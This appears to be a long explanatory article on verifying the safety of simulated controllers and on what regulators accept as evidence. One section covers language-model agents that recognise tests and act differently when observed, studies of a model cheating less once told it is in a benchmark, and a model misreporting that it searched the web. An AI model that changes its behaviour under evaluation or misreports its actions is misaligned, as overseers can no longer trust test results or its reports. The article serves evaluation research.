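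One method starts with a linear approximation of the system and calculates an ellipsoid of states from which a simple linear controller provably stays within all limits. It then trains a neural network to handle starts from that ellipsoid and verifies it by statistical model checking, which runs the network from random starts until the results support a stated bound. Any failure is added to the training set, and verification restarts from scratch after retraining. Once the network passes, the method stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process. When an axis can't grow any further, the method fixes its length and continues with the others.

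The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified ones for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor with twelve variables. If both figures are ratios of volume, as the method's objective suggests, each axis grew by an average of about 57% in both cases, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because its region has more dimensions.

The guarantee for the larger region is much weaker than the one for the original ellipsoid. It is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of random starts lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps. By the zero-failure formula, establishing this takes 459 runs without a violation. The original guarantee covers every start and has no time limit, but it holds only for the linear approximation with a different controller. The 224-fold growth is therefore a comparison between regions backed by different kinds of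 evidence, and neither guarantee implies the other.

Uniform sampling also rarely tests the centre of a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid, because nearly all the volume lies close to the surface. The inner half, measured by radius, contains only 1/4,096 of the volume. A controller that failed from every start in that inner half would still satisfy the 1% guarantee, and 459 random starts would miss the flaw 89% of the time. Such a flaw would be strange, but it would matter because most real flights probably begin near the centre. The operator can avoid the problem by drawing the starts from the declared mix instead.

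The method also attempts verification again after every retraining and every enlargement. The 1% error allowance has to cover all of these attempts combined, as with any repeated test.

The experiments nonetheless show the value of testing a whole region. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning had converged to similar average returns, but they broke the limits in 15% to 54% of runs started from the enlarged quadrotor region. Curcio and colleagues also flew their own two networks on a real quadrotor in an indoor cage. Both networks completed the course with a powerful fan blowing, and the linear controller did not.

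Before those flights, Curcio and colleagues tested the networks in a second, more detailed simulator. The final networks completed the course, but the networks from the first stage of training failed, although they had passed verification on the original ellipsoid in the first simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to reality. But the final networks had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training. It does show that a controller can pass statistical verification in one simulator and crash in another.

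An operator could allow the drone to begin its descent only from a state inside a verified region. For this rule to support the 0.1% limit, the starting states in the tests would have to follow the distribution of states in which drones actually arrive in that region.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Random testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. If fatal crashes occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is about e^(−rm). Setting this to 5% gives

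m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the software changed during that time, the earlier miles might no longer be good evidence of its safety.

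The drone's 0.1% limit is lenient by comparison. A fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day would have about one crash a day at that limit, so its operator might prefer a limit of one crash in ten million landings, or one in 27 years. Showing that the controller meets that limit takes 30 million simulated landings without a crash. A simulator that computes a million steps a second could run them in 50 minutes, but one that takes an hour per landing would need 3,400 years.

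### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws situations from a chosen distribution q instead of the declared mix p. Importance weights make the correction, as in Dejavu: each failure counts p(x)/q(x) times. The estimate of the failure rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) · cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. On average this equals the true rate, provided that q gives some probability to every situation in which a failure can occur.

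In the earlier example, 1% of landings are in high wind, 5% of those end in a crash, and the overall crash rate is 0.05%. A test of 1,000 landings with the usual share of high wind would most likely include no crash or one. If the tester puts high wind into half of the 1,000 landings, about 25 end in a crash. Each crash is then given a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is about 25 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.05%. Without the extra high-wind landings, the tester would need about 50,000 landings to see 25 crashes.

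The method depends on knowing where failures are likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned this from data. They studied a simulated racing car and a humanoid that has to stay on its feet. The humanoid's controller fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing would take about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more episodes than the controller was trained on. Those episodes would also include far too few falls for a program to learn what causes them.

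Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the same controller, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a network on those failures to predict f(x), the probability of failure from any starting condition x. They proved that the best sampling distribution is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), where p(x) is the natural frequency of x, and used the network's prediction in place of the true f(x). A condition with a 1% chance of failure then comes up ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency, as one with a 0.01% chance.

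To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, the method needed 750 episodes for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000. A factor of three is coarse for an operator with a fixed limit on the failure rate, because a true rate of 0.1% could be estimated as 0.034%.

The gains were much larger when the aim was only to find one failure. The median number of episodes needed fell from 1,000 to 5 for the car and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, or by factors of 198 and 3,100. Finding one failure is easier because any failure will do, whereas estimating the failure rate requires accounting for every kind of failure.

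Similar methods have since been used to test real vehicles. In *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues reported training the traffic around the car under test to create dangerous situations at the right moments. They left the uneventful stretches that make up most driving out of the training data, so the algorithm learned from the few moments that matter. They tested a real automated car on a track among simulated vehicles, and reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

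### What importance sampling can't speed up

Such factors apply when failures occur where the tester expects them. Suppose the drone has another flaw that causes a crash in 0.05% of landings, and the tester's distribution includes those situations 100 times less often than the declared mix does. A campaign of 10,000 landings then has a 95% chance of missing the flaw, which makes the estimate too low. In the other 5% of campaigns, the flaw usually shows up once, and that one crash adds a full percentage point to the estimated crash rate. The estimates are correct on average, but almost no individual campaign produces one close to the true rate.

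Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates some failures. They were able to check their results against as many as 20 million ordinary episodes, but a tester with a slow simulator couldn't run that many. They suggest running ordinary tests alongside their method and relying on those tests if they turn up several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with flaws too rare for the ordinary tests to find.

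Importance sampling also doesn't shorten the zero-failure test. In the high-wind example, half of the test landings are in calm air, compared with 99% of real landings, so a flaw that appears only in calm air comes up about half as often in the tests as in service. To rule out a crash rate of 0.1% without assuming where crashes happen, the tester needs about 5,930 crash-free landings instead of 2,995. Any choice of q has this drawback, because testing some situations more often leaves a smaller share of the tests for the others.

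### When a search finds no failure

Some methods only look for failures and don't estimate how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, treats the search as a separate MDP. An adversary chooses the disturbances, such as the gust at each step. It is rewarded for causing a crash and penalized for each disturbance according to how unlikely it is, so it learns to find the most probable ways to crash. With normally distributed gusts, for example, one gust of three standard deviations carries the same total penalty as four of 1.5. The results help engineers decide which failures to fix first, because a crash caused by four ordinary gusts is a more urgent problem than one that requires hurricane-force winds.

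If the search finds nothing, the tester can't turn that into a bound on the crash rate. The zero-failure formula works because a random landing has a known chance of hitting any flaw that matters. For example, a flaw that causes a crash in 0.1% of landings has a 0.1% chance of showing up in each test. When a search picks landings by its own rule, this chance is unknown and may be zero. If ten thousand searches all drift towards the same strong crosswind, they provide no evidence about mirrored landing pads. In one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoid tests, a search that replayed every starting condition that had caused a failure in training found no failures, although the controller could still fall.

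A search supports a guarantee only if it also accounts for the places where it found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN accounts for them by computing a bound for every piece of the box after its search finds none. Random testing uses known sampling probabilities to account for them.

A search that finds one crash refutes the claim that the drone never crashes, but it doesn't show that the crash rate exceeds 0.1%, because the situation that caused the crash may be extremely rare. To reject the controller for exceeding that rate, the tester has to show that the situations that lead to crashes have a total probability above 0.1%. Known failures aren't enough to certify the controller either, because certification requires an upper bound on the crash rate and they only give a lower bound.

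The search for failures should therefore come before the drone's final test. Fixing what it finds makes the network more likely to pass, but only the random landings count towards the certificate.

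## What happens when deployment differs from the tests?

The drone's certificate covers landings drawn from the declared mix. Deployment can differ from that mix in several ways. Known conditions can become more common, as when an operator tests for mild weather and then flies in a windy autumn. The dynamics can change, such as when worn propellers give less thrust for the same command. People and other machines can react to the controller. The drone can also meet conditions that the simulator doesn't model, such as snow stirred up by the propellers.

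### Correcting for a changed mix

Suppose for now that only the mix changes, so that any given situation is as dangerous in service as it was in the tests. Write P for the distribution of situations in the tests and Q for the distribution in service. Two bounds follow from the definitions:

p_use ≤ p_test + TV(P, Q)

p_use ≤ C · p_test

The first bound holds because the probability of any event, including a crash, differs between P and Q by at most the total variation distance TV(P, Q). In the second, C is the largest density ratio, so no situation is more than C times as frequent in service as in the tests.

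If the tested crash rate is 0.05% and no condition is more than five times as frequent in use as in the tests, the crash rate in use could be as high as 0.25%, which exceeds the operator's limit. To pass, the controller needs a tested rate of at most 0.02%. Showing that takes 14,978 crash-free landings instead of 2,995.

Which bound is better depends on the change. In the earlier wind example, 1% of test landings happen in high wind, and all the crashes occur in those landings, for an overall crash rate of 0.05%. If high wind makes up 3% of landings in service, C is 3 and the bound is 0.15%, exactly the true crash rate. The total variation distance is two percentage points, so the additive bound is 2.05%, which is loose because it allows for a crash on every extra high-wind landing.

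The additive bound works better for snow. If the tests included no snow and 0.02% of service landings are in it, C is infinite, so multiplying by C gives no useful limit on the crash rate. The additive bound is only 0.07%, so the drone passes. An operator can also combine the two corrections. If a share u of service landings is in untested conditions, and every other condition is at most C times as frequent in service as in the tests, the crash rate in service is at most u + C · p_test.

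Weather records can supply the ratio for wind. But a full situation also includes the light, the surface of the pad and everything near it. Nobody knows before service begins how often those conditions will occur, so C is partly an assumption.

Both bounds also work for changed dynamics if a "situation" means the whole course of a landing, but small changes then add up, as per-step simulator errors do. If each next state is at most 1.01 times as likely in service, C for 100 steps can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7. Tangri and Calliess use a version of the simulation lemma that also covers different starting states. It bounds the change in a controller's expected total cost by

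c_max/(1−γ) · ( ε₀ + γε_T/(1−γ) )

where c_max is the highest cost per step, ε₀ is the total variation distance between the starting states, and ε_T is the average distance between the next-state distributions along the controller's simulated runs. At γ = 0.99, ε_T counts 99 times as much as ε₀, because a change in the starting state acts once and a change in the dynamics acts at every step.

Other agents are harder to account for, because the mix of situations then depends on the controller. Suppose people kept away from the old controller's rough descents, but the new one is so gentle that children walk underneath. Recordings of the old controller's flights contain no children near the pad, so they give no usable value of C. A tester can add simulated pedestrians, but the result then depends on how closely they react like real people, who may have months to get used to the drone. Fencing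 off the pad may provide better evidence of safety than a more elaborate pedestrian model.

### Planning for the worst case

Instead of correcting the crash rate after the test, an engineer can look for a controller that copes with a whole range of dynamics. The mathematical form of this idea is the robust MDP. It replaces the simulator's transition probabilities with an uncertainty set U, usually all the tables whose next-state distributions lie within some distance σ of the simulator's for every state and action. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst table in the set:

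V_rob(s) = min over P in U of V_P(s)

A planner can maximise this worst-case value with a small change to value iteration. When it averages the values of the next states, it uses the worst distribution in the set instead of the simulator's. If the set is defined by total variation distance, the worst distribution moves probability σ from the best next states to the worst one. For example, if the simulator gives a 1% chance of a crash and σ is 1%, the planner uses 2%.

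The planner can draw samples only from the simulator, so one might expect this caution to require more of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the answer depends on how the set measures distance. With total variation, the number of samples for an ε-optimal robust policy is about

SA/((1−γ)²ε²) · min( 1/(1−γ), 1/σ )

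which is never more than the SA/((1−γ)³ε²) of ordinary planning. With the χ² divergence, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability, it can be far more. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, obtained the tightest bounds so far for sets based on the KL divergence. The table applies these results to the earlier example of a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. For KL it assumes that the rarest possible transition has a probability of one in a million.

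| Uncertainty set | Samples |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary planning) | 10¹³ |
| Total variation, σ = 0.01 | 10¹³ |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 10¹² |
| χ², σ = 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| KL, size 1 | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| KL, size 13.8 or more | 10¹³ |

Rare events explain most of these differences. A χ² set of size 1 lets an adversary raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to about one in a thousand. The planner therefore needs accurate estimates of such outcomes, even though they rarely appear in its samples. With total variation, the adversary can move probability σ to the worst state however unlikely that state was, so its original probability matters much less. A large σ even reduces the number of samples needed for planning, because an adversary who can divert a tenth of the probability at every step makes the distant future nearly irrelevant.

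In the last row of the table, the KL set is so large that the adversary can make any possible transition certain. The planner then only needs a list of the possible transitions, which it can get by sampling until each one has appeared.

The choice of distance also determines whether the set can include causes of crashes that the simulator lacks. Under KL or χ², an outcome with zero probability in the simulator has zero probability in every distribution in the set. If the simulator has no snow, an engineer worried about snow would need total variation or another distance that allows new outcomes.

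But total variation is very pessimistic for the drone. With σ = 0.1%, the adversary can add all 9.5 percentage points that a per-step error of that size allows. Every controller then exceeds the operator's limit in the worst case, even one that never crashes in the simulator.

Part of this pessimism comes from an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. A heavier battery affects a drone consistently throughout its flight, so a rectangular set contains many combinations that no real drone could show. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) works out how many samples are needed under total variation for tasks that continue indefinitely without discounting, but it leaves for future work sets in which changes are linked across states and actions.

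### Domain randomisation

Robotics engineers more often use domain randomisation, a less formal method related to robust MDPs. For each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as weight, friction, delay and lighting, so the controller has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. Tangri and Calliess call this the de facto tool for crossing the sim-to-real gap, but note that it gives no safety guarantee at deployment.

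There is good evidence that varying the simulator during training can help a controller handle conditions outside the range it trained on. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube entirely in randomised simulators. The real hand kept working, though less well, when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, even though its training had included neither change. But the hand solved the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such training can keep failures to one in a thousand.

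Domain randomisation usually aims for good average performance over the simulated range, which can mislead when a property stays fixed in service. Suppose the simulator draws the drone's weight uniformly between 450 and 550 grams, and the controller crashes in 5% of landings if the drone weighs more than 549 grams and never otherwise. The average crash rate is 0.05%, so the controller passes, but a real drone that weighs 549.5 grams will crash in 5% of its landings. Neither correction for shift helps here, because the density ratio between one fixed weight and a continuous range is infinite, and their total variation distance is 1.

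The tester can avoid this by testing each setting separately. Testing twenty weights takes 20 × 2,995 = 59,900 crash-free landings. The tester doesn't need a union bound, because a controller that is unsafe at any one weight must pass the test at that weight to be certified, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. Six properties with ten settings each make a million combinations, which take about 3 billion landings, or three and a half days at a million steps a second. Even then, a fault like the one above 549 grams could lie between two tested settings, so the tester also has to assume that the crash rate changes smoothly.

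### Who can say that the set contains reality?

Any guarantee from an uncertainty set or a range of simulators holds only if the real system lies inside it, which nobody can confirm in advance. The problem is small for properties such as weight or delay, because engineers can measure them and make the range somewhat wider. It is much worse for differences between simulation and deployment that nobody has listed.

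Enlarging the set until it is certain to contain reality does not work either, because even a small allowance per step raises the worst case far above the operator's limit. Engineers also cannot check the set from experience before service starts, because they would need 5,990 service landings, with none outside the set, to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% fall outside it. They would also need a reliable way to recognise a landing outside the set.

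The operator can restrict where the drone flies. An operational design domain is a declared list of conditions in which a system may operate, such as a maximum wind speed, a maximum load and a set of inspected landing pads. Regulators also give such domains a legal role. A list of permitted pads is safer than a list of forbidden hazards, because it excludes an uninspected mirrored pad even if nobody has considered that mirrors might be a hazard. However, the operator can enforce only written conditions that the drone or its crew can check.

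Run-time monitoring is meant to cover the rest. A monitor is a program that compares incoming sensor data with data from the tests and calls off the landing if they look unfamiliar. It doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share u of landings is in unfamiliar conditions, the monitor detects a fraction d of them in time, and every undetected one ends in a crash. If diverted landings are safe, unfamiliar conditions add at most

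u(1−d)

to the crash rate. With u at 0.5%, a monitor that catches 90% keeps this within 0.05 percentage points.

The monitor's false alarms are much easier to measure than its misses because they occur on ordinary flights. In a fleet that makes 1,000 familiar landings a day, a threshold that triggers on 1% of them would cause about ten unnecessary diversions daily. Measuring the detection rate d requires examples of unfamiliar conditions. Detecting all 29 in 29 trials would show that d is at least 90%, at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of condition in those trials.

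Experiments with images show that a reasonable monitor for unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image is. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to photographs of animals and vehicles. Later detectors handle that pair much better, but *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that in several general settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. A detector therefore needs some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

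An alarm can also come too late to prevent a crash. The system of Sun and colleagues has a 120-millisecond delay, during which a drone falling at 3 metres per second drops 36 centimetres. The drone then needs another 23 centimetres to stop, so the alarm has to come at a height of at least about 60 centimetres. Testers therefore have to evaluate the controller, the monitor and the escape manoeuvre together.

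Monitoring works well for conditions that build up slowly and show in the sensors, such as rising wind, but poorly for a surface that looks normal until the last half-metre.

### When an agent can recognise a test

Developers also use simulators to test language-model agents, which carry out computer tasks by reading messages, running commands and editing files. In a simulated workplace, a second language model often writes the user's messages and the tools' output. As with the drone, the developer wants to know how often the agent would do something harmful after deployment, such as deleting data without permission.

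Suppose one of these agents never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 1% of other tasks. If it recognises every test, it will pass all of them, whether there are 2,995 or 3 million, and then misbehave in service at ten times a 0.1% limit. More samples from the same simulator only make the estimate more precise for situations that look like tests. The multiplicative correction fails because the situations in which the agent misbehaves never occur in the tests, so C is infinite.

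The landing network's target mask is also cleaner in simulation than in deployment, but engineers can reduce that difference by modelling the camera system's errors. Any remaining cue could be enough to change a capable agent's behaviour.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

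*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer collection of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two apart, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. These scores may partly reflect something other than recognition of tests, because in a separate experiment on real-use transcripts alone, which model had written the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores.

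Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found more direct evidence of such shortcuts in 37 smaller open models. The best model scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819. On prompts whose format and purpose varied independently, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the format of benchmark questions.

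The gap can be much larger for a developer's own tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It flagged 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of its judgements seemed to depend on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The total variation distance between test and real transcripts is therefore at least about 93 percentage points, which makes the additive correction useless too.

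A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so many developers also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. These counts can understate awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that in one set of safety evaluations, except for a jailbreak test, its model mentions tests about as often as in real use, but warns that not mentioning a test is not evidence that the model is unaware of it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to near American levels within a few months.

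### Does recognition change behaviour?

An agent's recognition that it is being tested affects the test's validity only if it changes what the agent does. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, and the change does not always make the agent look safer.

Several results suggest that awareness of being tested has a small effect on a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found limited effects when models said they were in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but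 telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore look less safe than it is.

Nayan and colleagues also found that, across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The results therefore do not simply show that models behave better when observed.

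The most recent models may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. With one added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This is one task, chosen because it seemed likely to show an effect, but a safety case that depends on the tested rate would still need to account for a fivefold difference.

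*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, reviewers judged that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the resulting changes in behavior, and without that nobody can correct the test results for them.

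Anthropic did not publish full results from three simulated extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail. It explained that Claude Haiku 4.5 had shown so many signs of recognising the scenarios that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Making tests more like real use

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated audits harder to recognise. One model plays the user and the tools, and drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the one most like real use. The researchers then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it rated the audit as more realistic. A perfect imitation would score about 50%.

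The method raised this score from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the more capable Opus 4.8. In the realistic versions of the audits, Sonnet 4.6 showed more worrying behaviour and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed less, partly because the scenarios no longer contained blunt provocations. A realistic test can therefore measure something different from the test it replaces.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between an agent suspecting a test because of the task and suspecting one because of the simulated environment. If a task looks like a test even when a real user sets it, the agent will be just as suspicious in deployment, so the test can still predict its behaviour. Only differences between the simulated and real environments undermine the prediction.

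Williams and colleagues build the test from real use. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. The rate of bad replies serves as a forecast of the new model's rate in real use, which they can check after release. They applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. By all three of their measures, the rate at which models judged a conversation to be a test was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

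The forecasts were informative but rough. They got the direction of change right 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. In the categories where the team could compare methods, they were right 92% of the time, against 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But their predictions of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

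Williams and colleagues split the errors into two parts that match the last two terms of the drone's decomposition. One part comes from differences between the simulated and real environments, and the other from changes in what users ask. The environment differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is still considerable for someone with a fixed limit, because a forecast would have to be below 0.04% to ensure a rate below 0.1%.

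Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' output. At first, a model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool output and read-only access to network services. The comparison covered coding work by OpenAI employees, for which the team had the complete code. The company has since used a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, although the card lists the model's ability to recognise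 tests among the limits on its results.

Real usage also contains few of the situations that matter most. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for such cases, but add that it would miss failures that depend on abilities or tools the earlier model lacked, since no past conversation would involve them.

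## What simulation evidence do regulators accept?

Regulators in several industries accept simulated tests as evidence, but almost always alongside real-world trials. Only a few set a numerical limit like the one the drone's operator wants. The newest detailed rules on simulators are for self-driving vehicles.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems, Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Their technical requirements are similar, but they belong to different treaties. Both require a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A government approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under the global regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated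 Driving Systems* (2026). The United States takes part only in the treaty behind the global regulation. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) how each signatory then starts its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), expect Canada to update its vehicle standards over the coming years.

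Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect in about a month, but a formal United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. This fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

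According to a summary in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the global regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation and on tracks and roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after deployment.

The UN's earlier validation guidelines explain why all three kinds of test are necessary. Simulation can run many scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage. A track test puts the real vehicle through a few of the same scenarios under controlled conditions, so engineers can compare the results with those from simulation. Road tests expose the vehicle to situations nobody thought to list, but engineers can't repeat those situations exactly.

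Manufacturers must also show that the tests themselves are credible. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, this applies to track and road tests as well as simulation. London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft called for a description of each simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, with numerical estimates of error and an explanation for any mismatch with real results. He works for a company that sells simulators, so he has an interest in strict rules, but he also points out that the draft sets no minimum fidelity and that a simulator's quality only has to be in proportion to the risk. Two weeks before the vote, a further proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain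 separately.

Under rules like these, the drone's manufacturer would have to measure and explain the sim-to-real gap, but would not have to prove that the gap is below 0.05 percentage points or any other fixed figure.

The assessor can order tests to check the manufacturer's results. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises proposals for the accompanying guidance from the European Commission and the engineering association SAE. The Commission's proposal would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within the simulator's capabilities, and would let the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. SAE proposed describing the tests as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests, except for road tests that nobody can replicate precisely. The guidance was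 still a draft, due to go to a UN working party in September 2026.

The rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but they don't express that standard as a failure rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft had no single performance metric. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

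### Qualifying the simulator

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a common method for judging whether a simulator is good enough to support such a safety case. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes qualification at three levels:

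- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its makers developed it
- the way its users apply it

The first level covers the simulator's fidelity. The other two, which are easy to neglect, cover its development process and its use. A drone simulator could match last month's flights perfectly and then become inaccurate after an untested software update. Even a sound simulator could give a misleading result if a tester used it for winds stronger than any in the validation flights.

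Qualifying a simulator is not the same as approving a vehicle. Highways News describes the specification as supporting the evidence that Regulation 185 requires, not replacing it. Qualification also doesn't put a bound on the simulator's error for a new controller, and the robot comparisons showed how much that error can vary between controllers.

### Europe and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for approving fully automated vehicles four years before the UN did. Approval combines an audit, listed traffic scenarios, physical tests and in-service reporting. The criteria for assessing a simulator are capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Accuracy is how well the simulator reproduces the target data, and correctness is how sound its data and algorithms are. The EU's research centre, the JRC, has written technical guidance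 on this assessment. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, includes similar principles.

Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote in the 2022 text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative level for comparable transport services. By the same arithmetic as for driving distances, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. The regulation originally covered only small series, with at most 1,500 passenger cars of a type per year, and that many cars driving day and night would need more than two years to accumulate those hours.

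Nobody can collect such evidence before approval. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that Europe has therefore moved part of the testing onto public roads. He says road testing and surveillance after approval dissolve "the boundary between testing and deployment" and make the public subjects of an experiment. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, so regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once vehicles are in use.

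He is right that approval leaves much of the risk unmeasured. For very rare failures, the only alternatives are to trust the simulator completely or to keep the vehicles off the road. A regulator can still control how many people bear the risk by limiting the fleet's size and operating domain at first and requiring reports before either grows. The argument is weaker for the drone, because an operator could make 2,995 landings on a closed site before the drone landed near the public.

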